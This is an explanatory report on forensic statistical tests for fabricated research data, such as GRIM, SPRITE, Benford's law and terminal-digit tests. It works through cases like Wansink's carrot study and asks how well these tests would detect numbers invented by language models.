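# Forensic statistical tests for fabricated data applied to numbers invented by language models

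## What forensic tests look for and how language models produce numbers

In research, a forensic test examines only the reported numbers to check whether they could, or plausibly would, have come from the study described. Such tests have helped expose psychologists, anaesthetists and other researchers who made up their data. Nearly all experience with these tests involves data invented by people. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can now produce a plausible table of patient data in under a minute, and it is an open question whether the same tests can expose numbers a model invented.

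The record of forensic tests against human fabricators does not establish whether they work on numbers invented by language models. That record is also more limited than its famous cases suggest. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of the methods used in psychology, points out that investigators often devised a method only after they suspected someone and based it on the anomalies in that one case, so it may not work in others. Many of the tests also rely on habits people have when they invent numbers. A language model's numbers may or may not show the same patterns, depending on how the model produces them.

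### Arithmetic and imitated chance

Some forensic tests rely on arithmetic. GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. Ages in whole years add up to a whole number, so the mean of twenty such ages must be a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports a mean age of 59.63 for twenty patients therefore contains an error. SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) builds possible datasets from a reported mean, standard deviation, sample size and range, so that a reader can judge whether any of them looks like real data.

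Arithmetic tests do not rely on a theory of how fabricators behave. GRIM needs only whole-number data and a known sample size, conditions set out in *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026). But Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that GRIM and SPRITE will find nothing if someone invents plausible patients and then calculates the statistics correctly. Statcheck, software that recalculates the test results printed in a paper, will also find nothing in that case.

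The other foundation of these tests is that real measurements scatter by chance. Statisticians can calculate roughly how much, and people who invent measurements tend to get the scatter wrong. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn examined a paper in which the psychologist Lawrence Sanna claimed that being high up makes people kinder. The means in its three studies differed a good deal, but the standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual values spread around their mean) were almost identical. Chance alone should have made them differ more. Simonsohn ran 100,000 simulations of random sampling, and according to Crone and Green, standard deviations as similar as Sanna's appeared in 0.015% of them. Sanna left his post and journals retracted five of his papers.

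Simonsohn's calculation, like most tests of this kind, starts from a null hypothesis and produces a p-value. The null hypothesis is an assumption about how the numbers arose, in this case that the standard deviations came from ordinary random samples. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, and in Sanna's case it was 0.00015. A very small p-value raises a flag, meaning that the result needs explaining. A flag does not prove fabrication, since a copying error or a null hypothesis that was wrong for that kind of data can also raise one. Nor is the p-value the probability that the data are genuine. A test's false-positive rate is the share of genuine datasets or papers that it wrongly flags, which matters a great deal when most of the papers examined are honest.

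A flag also doesn't show intent. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* adopts the definition of fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", which doesn't cover documented simulation. People often make synthetic data openly, to teach statistics or to share the pattern of a medical dataset without exposing any patient. For *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (2025), researchers asked a language model for 159 rows of fish measurements with a stated list of correlations, then scored the results for fidelity and privacy. This was ordinary research, but publishing the same rows in a fisheries journal as measurements of a real catch would be fraud. Every forensic test would return the same result in both cases. In a passage quoted by Polytechnique Insights, James Heathers, one of the inventors of GRIM and SPRITE, describes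 the purpose of such testing as evaluating the consistency of research rather than finding fraud.

### What the examiner has to work with

The tests an examiner can run depend on what the researchers have released. Almost every paper prints summary statistics such as means, standard deviations, counts and percentages. These are enough for GRIM, SPRITE and comparisons of standard deviations like Simonsohn's. In a randomised trial they also allow a baseline-balance test, which checks whether the groups differ before treatment by about as much as chance would produce. However, printed tables seldom show how the baseline characteristics are correlated (heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, for instance). Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirm mathematically that without those correlations it is extremely hard to prove a baseline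 table inconsistent with chance.

Individual participant data, the raw dataset with one row for each participant or visit, allow many more checks. An examiner can count first digits and compare them with Benford's law, the rule that in many collections of numbers the first digit d occurs with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). Terminal digits, the last recorded digits, should often be spread evenly over 0 to 9. The examiner can also check the shape of each variable's distribution, the correlations between variables and any duplicates. Large numbers of duplicated rows were among the anomalies that led three young researchers to report the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had fabricated data for 55 of his publications. Companies and universities that run trials apply similar checks during a trial. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes comparing distributions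 and correlations across hospitals, and a method that flags repeated measurements of the same patient when they agree too closely. Most authors do not share their raw data, which limits the use of these checks.

The third object of examination is the results table, which reports what a paper's analyses found, such as regression coefficients, test statistics with their p-values, or, in computing research, accuracy scores for different systems. The entries depend on one another and on the surrounding text, so an examiner can recalculate a p-value from its test statistic or check a percentage against its count. GRIM's logic works on an accuracy score if the number of test questions is known, because the score is a count divided by a total, but it does not work on a regression coefficient, which is not calculated that way.

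### Two routes to a number

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model can produce an age of 63 in the same way as the word "patient", without calculating the age. In this report, numbers produced this way are called "directly written numbers".

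The numbers are not properly random, even though the process includes a random pick, because the probabilities over tokens need not match the distribution the user asked for. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini and Qwen models for a single random number, over a thousand separate times, and compared the answers with the requested distribution. When Gemini 3.0 Pro was asked to draw from a standard bell curve, the p-value was near 10⁻⁴². Adjusting the temperature, a setting that evens out or sharpens the token probabilities, did not fix the problem in the models where this was tried. Much of the error is overuse of certain numbers, such as 7 and 42. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) attributes this tendency to human biases in the training text, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions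 makes it stronger.

A fabricated dataset is a list, however, and models match a requested distribution more closely when they write a whole list at once than when they give one value per call. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) mainly tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked in separate calls for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of them. They also gave it five simple targets, such as a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, and asked for a whole list of examples in one reply. The average error in the lists' proportions was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for single draws.

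Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found worse results in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers in one reply from each of fifteen distributions. The median model passed the statistical test on one distribution, and the best passed six. When each number was requested separately, ten of the eleven models passed none. Differences in the tasks partly explain the gap between these results and Jang's. Jang's targets had at most five possible answers, while most of Zhao's were continuous distributions, and with 1,000 values the test could detect small errors even when a model got the rough shape right.

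Such lists do seem to have patterns in their order. Gu and colleagues found that lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat themselves every ten numbers, and that when the model could see its earlier answers, it tended to jump away from the last one. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, whose numbers had a better overall distribution than single draws but were linked to their neighbours. Numbers from models can also vary too little. Zhao and colleagues had six models write descriptions of people, one per request, and specified a standard deviation of 10 cm for height. The actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm.

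These experiments give a forensic examiner indirect evidence, because they test whether numbers follow a distribution that the experimenter chose. An examiner checking someone else's data has no chosen distribution to test against, and real patient data do not follow textbook distributions either. Departures from a distribution are also harder to detect in small samples, and many trials are small.

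In the second route, the model writes computer code that calls a random-number routine to draw the values. The results are code-generated numbers. Zhao and colleagues call this approach the mainstream practice where statistical rigour matters. In *FASTGEN* (2025), a method for making synthetic tables, the model estimates the type of distribution a column follows and its parameters, then writes a script that samples from it. The routine adds random scatter to the shape the model chose, and does this far better than a person or a model writing digits.

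As Anikin (2025) observes in *Can I trust this paper?*, data from a realistic algorithm show no obvious digit preference, but the groups in a trial may match too well, and the correlations of real data may be missing. For example, *Making Sense of Data in the Wild* (2025) includes a script that a language model wrote to produce a table of cars. The script draws the manufacturer from one list of five and the model name from another list of five, independently. It can therefore label a Nissan Quest as a BMW, and about four rows in five will contain a mismatch. Another script in the same paper fixes the seed, the number from which the random-number routine starts, so everyone who runs it with the same settings gets identical "random" data.

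A model can also copy or alter existing data. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* includes resampling values from real samples among its methods of faking tumour measurements. Copied values keep the digits of real measurements, so an examiner would have to look for repetition rather than unusual digits.

### Twenty ages

Suppose that a study recruited patients between 40 and 80 years old, and that someone wants twenty invented ages with a mean of about 60 and a standard deviation of 12. Here is a list of the kind that might come from writing the digits directly. It is an illustration composed to make the marks visible, not the output of any model:

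52, 67, 45, 58, 63, 71, 49, 55, 62, 68, 47, 59, 73, 54, 61, 66, 51, 57, 64, 70

Every age is possible, and the mean, 59.60, is close to the one requested. But the standard deviation is only 8.3, and the ages keep rising for a few places and then dropping back. They form six rising runs, while twenty different values in random order would form ten or eleven on average. No age occurs twice. Two ages drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 fall on the same whole year about 2.4% of the time, and twenty ages make 190 pairs, so four or five matching pairs would be typical. Fewer than one random list in a hundred would have none. A mean reported with the list but not calculated from the ages might well fail the GRIM test.

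A program that draws twenty values from the bell curve and rounds them to whole years should leave none of these marks. Repeats will occur at the usual rate, the order will be patternless, and a mean that the program calculates will satisfy GRIM. But a bell curve has no upper or lower bound, so on average nearly two of the twenty ages will fall outside the limits of 40 and 80. Some scripts move such values to the nearest limit, which produces a small cluster of patients aged exactly 40 or exactly 80. If the program draws blood pressure in a separate step, blood pressure will also be unrelated to age.

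None of this would prove fabrication with only twenty values, because a patient examiner can find something odd in almost any short list, including real clinic data. The contrast between numbers a model writes directly and numbers it generates with code is more useful for choosing a test. Directly written numbers are likely to go wrong in their digits and order, while for code-generated numbers, checking the limits of each variable and the relationships between variables looks more promising.

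The reader of a finished dataset usually does not know whether a language model wrote the numbers directly or a script generated them, because a spreadsheet does not record this. The fabricated 2023 trial on the eye disease keratoconus is unusual because its makers said how they had produced it. Even the person who requested the data may not know. The prompt for the fish measurements, for example, asked for a downloadable Excel file and left the method to the model. One paper can also combine both methods, with patient data from a script and a summary table that the model wrote directly. A clean result on terminal digits is therefore compatible with genuine data, code-generated data and data copied from elsewhere.

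## Checking whether reported means and standard deviations are possible

When authors publish only summary statistics, an examiner can first check whether any dataset could have produced them. The GRIM test does this for the means of whole-number data, such as answers on a 1-to-7 scale or symptom counts.

### From a mean back to a total

Suppose that 27 people answered one question on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The GRIM procedure, which Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced to psychology, runs backwards from the mean to the total:

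1. Multiply the mean by the sample size: 3.47 × 27 = 93.69.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 93 and 94.
3. Divide each by the sample size: 93/27 = 3.4444 and 94/27 = 3.4815.
4. Round to the number of decimals in the paper: 3.44 and 3.48.
5. Compare these with the reported mean. Neither is 3.47, so no set of 27 whole-number answers has that mean.

Another way to do the same calculation is to treat the printed 3.47 as any value from 3.465 up to, but not including, 3.475. Multiplied by 27, that range runs from 93.555 to 93.825 and contains no whole number, so the mean fails. For a mean with two decimals, the width of the multiplied range is the sample size times 0.01, which here is 0.27. With 100 or more people, the range is at least 1 wide and always contains a whole number, so every two-decimal mean passes.

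With 27 people, only 27 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so the other 73 are impossible. Brown and Heathers give the number of impossible endings as 10^D − N, where D is the number of decimals and N the sample size. The limit of 100 applies to the group behind each mean, so the test can still work on a study of 200 people that compares four groups of 50. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, so the test works on it up to a sample of about 1,000. If a paper reports that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with something, the figure is wrong, since 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

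### When the arithmetic does not apply

The commonest way to misuse GRIM is to get the divisor wrong. Many questionnaires average several items for each person, and the mean then comes from more answers than there are people. If each of the 27 people answered three items, there were 81 answers, and 281/81 is 3.47. The impossible mean becomes possible. (If the authors add up the items instead of averaging them, each person again has a whole-number score and the divisor goes back to 27.)

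This has led to at least one public dispute. Wisman and Shrira reported experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk applied GRIM as if each participant had given a single attractiveness rating, and found that several means were impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recounts the exchange and notes that some of these means are possible when the divisor is two or three times the number of participants.

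Age can mislead in a similar way. The test works if the researchers recorded age in completed years, but a computer that calculates age from a date of birth may keep the fraction. An examiner who doesn't know which happened can call the mean impossible only by assuming whole years. Dropped zeros cause a similar problem, because some software prints 3.40 as 3.4. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, but a mean of 3.40 is not.

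Rounding itself has more than one rule. Thirteen divided by eight is exactly 1.625, which most people would round to 1.63, while the statistical language R rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit and gives 1.62. Brown and Heathers accept either. The 2026 commentary on GRIM is stricter. It discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 patients in each group, where two reported means were 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which ordinary rounding turns into 5.68 and 5.78. The commentary counts both means as failures but labels them borderline. Under Brown and Heathers's rule they would pass, and the lenient rule seems the better one when an accusation might follow, since a reader cannot know how the authors' software treated the half. (The journal did later retract the trial, after concerns about its data and p-values.)

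### Standard deviations

Standard deviations also have gaps between their possible values. Jordan Anaya found this by simulating very large numbers of samples, and he called the resulting test GRIMMER. Allard, in *Analytic-GRIMMER*, reaches the same kind of check with a short piece of algebra. If every answer is a whole number, every squared answer is a whole number too, and so is their sum. That sum follows from the reported figures:

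sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + N × mean²

A second constraint is that the sum of the answers and the sum of their squares must be both odd or both even, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even.

In Allard's example, 18 people rated how guilty they felt about what they ate, with a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.47. The mean passes GRIM, because 62/18 rounds to 3.44. The standard deviation before rounding could be anything from 2.465 to 2.475. With a mean of exactly 62/18, those limits put the sum of the squared answers between 316.85 and 317.69, so it would have to be 317. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so answers that add up to 62 must have an even sum of squares. The reported standard deviation is therefore impossible, and the nearest possible ones are 2.45 and 2.48.

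To see how much the second check adds, Allard tested about 11 million combinations of mean, standard deviation and sample size, for samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM rejected 76% of them, and the check on the standard deviation rejected another 12%, about half of what GRIM had let through. He also generated 100,000 samples of whole numbers, and all of them passed, so there were no false positives when the checks' assumptions held. In practice, those assumptions sometimes don't hold.

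Neither test takes account of the ends of the scale. For a given mean, answers spread out most when they all sit at the two extremes, and this sets a ceiling on the standard deviation:

largest SD = √[(mean − lowest) × (highest − mean) × N/(N − 1)]

For a mean of 1.80 from 20 people on a scale from 1 to 7, the formula gives a maximum standard deviation of √(0.8 × 5.2 × 20/19), or about 2.09. Whole-number answers cannot reach this maximum, because the 20 answers must add up to 36 and no mixture of 1s and 7s alone does. The most spread-out set is seventeen 1s, one 5 and two 7s, with a standard deviation of 1.99. The smallest possible standard deviation is 0.41, from four 1s and sixteen 2s. Wallrich's R package *rsprite2* has a function that checks whether a standard deviation falls within the possible range.

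*The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024) discusses a published standard deviation that exceeds this limit. Heathers found it in a 2009 article by Gino, Gu and Zhong, who had asked people how guilty they felt about someone else's selfishness. On a scale from 1 to 5, one group had a mean of 4.61 and a standard deviation of 1.64. A mean that high leaves little room for low answers, so the largest possible standard deviation is about 1.19. Heathers guessed that the group had 41 people. If so, both figures pass the other two tests: 189/41 rounds to 4.61, and the sum of squares, 979, is odd, as it must be when the sum is odd. Crone and Green describe this weakness of GRIMMER in their review. The test allows for negative answers, so it can pass a standard deviation that is impossible on the scale used.

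The figure has several possible explanations, and the arithmetic is not enough to tell which is right. The blog post suggests that someone may have typed 4.61 for 3.61 and used the wrong number in later calculations, or that the mean and the standard deviation may come from two versions of the data, before and after the researchers excluded some participants. It also suggests that someone may have raised the mean on purpose to get a publishable result. A reader of the post suggested that the scale ran from 1 to 7, which would make the figures possible.

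### Rebuilding possible datasets

SPRITE builds samples that match a reported mean and standard deviation, so that readers can inspect them. In HackerNoon's *Introducing SPRITE and the Case of the Carthorse Child*, Heathers explains the method with twenty people who rate carrots from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 1.56. The algorithm starts from any sample with the right mean, such as twenty answers of 3. It then raises one answer to 4 and lowers another to 2, which keeps the mean at 3.00 and raises the standard deviation from zero to 0.32. The algorithm keeps shifting pairs apart without leaving the scale, and moves a pair closer together if the standard deviation gets too large. It stops when the standard deviation rounds to 1.56. One solution has two 1s, seven 2s, six 3s, two 4s and one each of 5, 6 and 7.

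SPRITE then starts again and finds another solution. After a few hundred rounds, the examiner can see what the solutions have in common. Crone and Green imagine 1,000 people rating their hopes for the future on a scale from 1 to 7. If every dataset that SPRITE can build uses only two of the seven answers, something is wrong, because among 1,000 people somebody will pick each of the others. Whether a pattern is suspicious also depends on what people are rating. The earlier example, with a mean of 1.80 and a standard deviation of 1.99, allows only one dataset, in which seventeen of the twenty people gave the lowest answer and two gave the highest. That would be odd for opinions about carrots but quite ordinary for a rare, severe symptom.

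Heathers's own case was a 2012 paper from Brian Wansink's Cornell Food and Brand Lab, which claimed that children eat more vegetables when the vegetables have attractive names. In one group of 45 children, the mean number of carrots served was 19.4 and the standard deviation was 19.9. Since no child can have fewer than zero carrots, a spread that wide requires some very large portions. Heathers generated 500 possible datasets and found that the largest portion in each was around 60 carrots. He then bought carrots and found that 60 small ones weighed about three quarters of a pound and 60 larger ones weighed more than a pound.

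Crone and Green, describing the same case, write that some children must have eaten 46 or more carrots, but this is too strong. By the formula for the largest standard deviation, a maximum of 40 would be enough if about half the children had no carrots and nearly all the rest had 40. SPRITE doesn't necessarily find every solution, so the extremes it finds are not strict limits. Still, 40 carrots is a lot for a child's lunch, and it is hard to believe that nearly every child had either 40 or none.

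The paper also had simpler problems. In the same table, the carrots eaten (11.3) and left over (6.7) did not add up to the carrots taken (17.1). A later correction specified matchstick carrots, which are much smaller than baby carrots, and changed the children's ages from 8–11 to 3–5. The journal eventually retracted the paper. The reconstruction had identified a paper with serious errors, but the size of the carrots explains some of the absurdity, and Heathers had warned at the time that his result might turn out not to matter. He gave more weight to a pattern of inconsistencies than to any single one. Investigators found such a pattern at Cornell, with at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities in four of the lab's papers, according to Crone and Green.

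### What the original data revealed

Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals, all containing the word "Likert", the name of a common kind of rating scale. They excluded 189, mainly because the articles had no suitable data or the groups were too large. Of the 71 they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. Nine teams cooperated, one of them by checking the figures itself. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and the causes were mostly ordinary. Some teams had excluded participants but still counted them in the reported sample size, and others had missing answers. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the mean and standard deviation of one group were included in the calculation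 for the other as if they were data from two more participants. Another blamed computer crashes and could find only an early version of its data. Two of the articles needed extensive corrections. In one case Brown and Heathers had misread a scale with several items as a single question, although the article had other errors. They report no invented data in any of the nine.

Twelve requests produced nothing useful. Five authors more or less refused, four agreed but never sent what was needed, two did not reply and one had become unreachable. A researcher who had made up the data would presumably be among these twelve, so the nine innocent explanations cannot be assumed to apply to all 21 cases. The survey does establish that impossible means are common in ordinary research. About half of the testable articles had one, so a single failure is very weak evidence of fabrication, by a person or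 by a model.

### Means that a language model writes

A model that writes a results table directly has no individual answers to average. If it picks the last two digits of each mean without calculating, and every ending from 00 to 99 is equally likely, then a mean from a group of N has about an N/100 chance of passing GRIM. Of ten means from groups of 27, about seven should fail, and there is a 97% chance that at least five will. These figures and those below are predictions from arithmetic.

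| People in each group | Expected failures among ten invented means | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 8.0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 27 | 7.3 | 2 in a million |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 6 in 100 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 35 in 100 |

Checking the standard deviations as well should make the test stricter. For a standard deviation of 1.5 and 27 people, rounding leaves the sum of squares uncertain over a range about 0.78 wide. The sum of squares must be a whole number, and it must be odd or even to match the sum of the scores, so only every second whole number is possible. About 39% of invented standard deviations would therefore pass. With 27% of invented means passing, roughly one invented pair in ten would pass both checks.

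None of the works discussed here reports a GRIM or SPRITE audit of statistics written by a language model. Mo and colleagues warn that generative AI could produce synthetic trials that escape the traditional checks, but they do not test the checks. The prediction could easily be wrong. Models overuse some numbers, and the mean of 20 people's whole-number scores can only end in a multiple of 0.05, so a model that often writes .50 or .25 would pass more than one time in five. A more serious problem is that a model might calculate the mean. Current systems can easily multiply and divide small numbers, especially if they can run code, and a model that first chose a total and then divided it by the number of people would pass every time. Nobody knows how often models do this when asked for a plausible table, and finding out would require measuring it.

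Even if seven in ten means fail, the examiner should interpret the result with care, because the reported sample size may be wrong. If 26 people answered and the paper reports 27, real means will fail at nearly the same rate as invented ones, because 19 of the 26 endings that are possible with 26 people are impossible with 27. Brown and Heathers found several wrong sample sizes among their nine cases. The examiner can check for this error by trying neighbouring sample sizes. Ten real means should all fit the true size, while ten invented ones are very unlikely to all fit any one nearby size. Missing answers complicate this check, since each mean may then have its own sample size. Someone might also have used a model only to retype a genuine table, and the model might have copied some digits wrongly, which would make the table unreliable without making the study fictitious.

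When a script generates whole-number rows and calculates their mean, that mean passes GRIM, as with the twenty ages. The standard deviation passes GRIMMER and stays within the limits of the scale, and SPRITE can find datasets that fit, since at least one exists. The tests can still catch a mismatch between the script and the paper. If the script draws values such as 3.2718 from a bell curve and never rounds them, but the paper describes whole-number answers from 1 to 7, the means will fail about as often as if the model had written them directly.

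## Testing first and last digits

An examiner who has the individual participant data can test the digits of the numbers as well as their means. Examiners usually test the first digits, whose frequencies they compare with Benford's law, and the last digits. Both tests are easy to run because they require no knowledge of the subject under study, so examiners can also easily apply them to unsuitable data.

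### Benford's law

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the early pages of logarithm books, which cover numbers starting with 1, were the most worn. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford published 20,229 values from 22 fields, including river lengths and death rates. Crone and Green report that these values fitted the law well.

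Steady growth shows why numbers often start with small digits. A town that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to go from 1,000 people to 2,000, but only six years to go from 8,000 to 9,000, so its population starts with 1 far more often than with 8. Many quantities that grow or vary by percentages behave the same way.

The law also covers later digits, where the lean towards small ones fades quickly. The expected percentages are:

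| Digit | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 30.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford’s Law*, describe when to expect this pattern. The numbers should span several orders of magnitude, for example from tens to hundreds of thousands, and most should be small, with a long tail of large ones. Numbers produced by multiplying or combining other numbers, such as regression coefficients, often qualify too. In a clinical trial, viral load or treatment cost might be suitable.

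Most of what a trial records is unsuitable for a Benford test of first digits. If a study recruits people aged 40 to 80, nearly every age starts with 4, 5, 6 or 7. Most adults have a systolic blood pressure between 100 and 199, so nearly every reading starts with 1. Answers on a scale from 1 to 7 can't start with 8 or 9. A Benford test would flag all three columns even if the data were genuine. Sometimes the second digit is still usable when the first is not. Eckhartt and Ruxton give the example of the FTSE 100 share index, which had never passed 8,000 at the time but whose later digits follow Benford's law reasonably well.

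Crone and Green say that exponential data do not fit the law, while Eckhartt and Ruxton say that they do. Exponential data fit it only approximately, with between about 27% and 33% of numbers starting with 1, depending on the unit of measurement. A test on 200 values would rarely detect the deviation, but a test on 10,000 probably would. The approximate fit also explains why Crone and Green say that the law depends on the unit while Eckhartt and Ruxton say that it does not. Changing units, such as from pounds to kilograms, preserves an exact fit but may alter an approximate one.

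### The last digit

The terminal-digit test checks whether each last digit appears about equally often, as it should in blood pressure readings from several hundred patients. In a reading of 137, the patient's health strongly affects the first digit and has some effect on the second, but hardly anything about the patient favours 137 over 136 or 138. The test works on ages and blood pressures, for which Benford's law is useless.

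The values must vary enough for the last digit to run through 0 to 9 repeatedly. If they are normally distributed, a standard deviation of at least five units in the last place keeps each digit's share within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. With less variation, the digits become uneven even in genuine data. If body temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and a thermometer reads to a tenth of a degree, the most common last digit can make up about 13% of readings and the least common about 7%.

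How people record measurements matters more. Staff who read a dial tend to round to the nearest 5 or 10, which produces too many 0s and 5s. A blood pressure gauge with marks every 2 mmHg encourages even numbers. Converting units can leave gaps. For example, heights from 60 to 74 whole inches, converted to whole centimetres, never end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. Software that drops final zeros leaves no decimals ending in 0, and can also mislead GRIM. Eckhartt and Ruxton describe animal behaviour experiments in which researchers stop the clock after a set time and record that time for every animal that has not yet moved. This repeats one round number and inflates the count of zeros.

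Most of these causes would affect other data from the same clinic or laboratory. Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend running the same test on comparable datasets that nobody suspects, ideally with an analyst who doesn't know which datasets are suspect. This seems close to essential for last digits, because a surplus of zeros is little evidence of fabrication if another hospital with the same gauges has it too.

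### How many values the test needs

The standard way to compare digits with their expected shares is Pearson's chi-square test:

X² = N × Σ (h − p)² / p

N is the number of values, h is the observed share of a digit, p is its expected share, and the sum runs over all the digits. For last digits, p is always 0.1. A larger X² means a worse fit. The conventional threshold for the ten last digits is 16.92, which X² exceeds by chance in 5% of samples when the true shares are even. For the nine first digits, the threshold is 15.51.

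For example, a set of 300 ages might have 45 that end in 7 and 45 that end in 8, where chance would give about 30 of each. The other 210 ages are spread over the remaining eight digits, with six digits at 26 and two at 27. Each digit contributes the squared difference between its count and 30, divided by 30. The 7s and 8s add 7.5 each and the other digits add 3.8 in total, so X² is 18.8. This exceeds the threshold, with a p-value of roughly 0.03.

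Real samples vary around such shares, so a more useful figure is the test's power, its chance of detecting a pattern of a given size. If 7 and 8 each end 15% of values in the long run and the other digits are equally common, a test on 300 values detects the pattern about nine times in ten. With 50 values, it does so only about one time in five. The fabricated keratoconus trial had a similar pattern, with too many ages ending in 7 or 8. In a trial of 50 patients, a test that finds nothing unusual in the ages gives almost no reassurance, even about a pattern this strong.

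Choosing the suspect digits before looking at the data can make fabrication easier to detect. With 50 values, testing only whether 7 and 8 together are too common detects the same pattern about 43% of the time, compared with 18% for the general test. But the reason for suspecting those digits has to come from outside the data being tested. Picking the two most common digits after seeing the counts and then testing them flags honest data far more than 5% of the time, as does testing twenty columns and reporting only the worst.

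The chi-square test also assumes that the values are independent. If every row in a dataset appears twice, the digit shares stay the same but N doubles, and so does X². Repeated visits by the same patient can also inflate X², to a lesser degree. A high X² may therefore be a sign of copying, even when the digits of the original values were unremarkable.

### Retracted spider studies

People who make up numbers sometimes get the first digits right. According to Crone and Green, Benford's law could not detect the made-up data in early experiments, where volunteers wrote down meaningless random numbers. Critics objected that nobody commits fraud that way. When volunteers invented numbers with a meaning, such as regression coefficients, the law did detect them. Eckhartt and Ruxton cite work by Andreas Diekmann suggesting that fabricators may arrive at plausible first digits by intuition and go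 wrong from the second digit on.

Eckhartt and Ruxton then tried the tests on real cases. They searched Royal Society journals for articles retracted over doubts about their data. Of the 23 results, two had suitable, usable data. Both were studies of personality in social spiders. For comparison, they chose three similar articles on animal personality that nobody had questioned. All five datasets consisted of times, such as how long an animal takes to start moving again.

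They compared three versions of the test on the first digits. One was the full chi-square test above. Another looks only at the average digit, which should be 3.44 under Benford's law:

X² = N × (average digit − 3.44)² / 6.06

The third, the Z-test, also uses the average but flags the data only if the average is too high. The rationale is that a naive fabricator will use all nine digits about equally, which would push the average up towards 5.

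The Z-test flagged none of the articles because it detects only average first digits that are too high, and in both retracted articles the average was too low. (The printed Z values do not match the formula in the article, but they are negative and the result would be the same.) The full chi-square test flagged both retracted articles and also one of the three comparison articles, which scored 18.90 against a threshold of 15.51. The two-sided test of the average flagged only the two retracted articles, for both first and second digits, and Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend it for screening.

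The clean separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the datasets differed greatly in size. The retracted articles supplied 1,063 and 1,436 values, and the comparison articles 164, 316 and 106. In the first retracted article, the recommended test gave a statistic of 12.53. The same departure would give about 3.7 in 316 values, just under the 3.84 needed for a flag, and less than 2 in the two smaller sets. So the test might not have flagged the comparison articles even if their digits had been as odd as those in the first retracted one. The full test's single false alarm is also weak evidence against it, because six tests on honest data at the 5% level will produce at least one flag about a quarter of the time.

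No one has shown that the problem with the spider data was invented digits. Close inspection revealed unexplained duplicate values, which can raise X² on their own. The tests would still have been useful, since the journals took almost six years to retract the articles. A direct search for duplicates would also have been useful, and its results would have been easier to interpret.

The test of the average can also miss some irregularities. An equal surplus of 4s and 5s among last digits would leave the average at the expected 4.5, so only the full test would detect it.

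### Fake tumours and trained classifiers

*Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* tested data faked by a computer, but not by a language model. The real data came from 100 tumour samples, each with measurements reflecting the number of copies of 17,156 genes. Bradshaw and Payne made 50 fake samples by each of three methods. The simplest picked a random number for each gene between the lowest and highest values in the real data. Resampling copied the value for each gene from a randomly chosen tumour. Imputation started with a real sample, deleted a tenth of its values, had a statistical program fill them in from the rest of the data, and repeated this until no original values remained.

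They trained five kinds of classifier to tell real samples from fake, first on the measurements themselves and then on just 20 numbers per sample, namely the frequencies of the digits 0 to 9 in the first and second places after the decimal point. They did not use leading digits, because laboratories rescale such data and keep the first digit within narrow limits. The classifiers' average accuracy over 50 repetitions was:

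| How the samples were faked | Using the measurements | Using digit frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Resampling | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Imputation | 66–100% | 96–100% |

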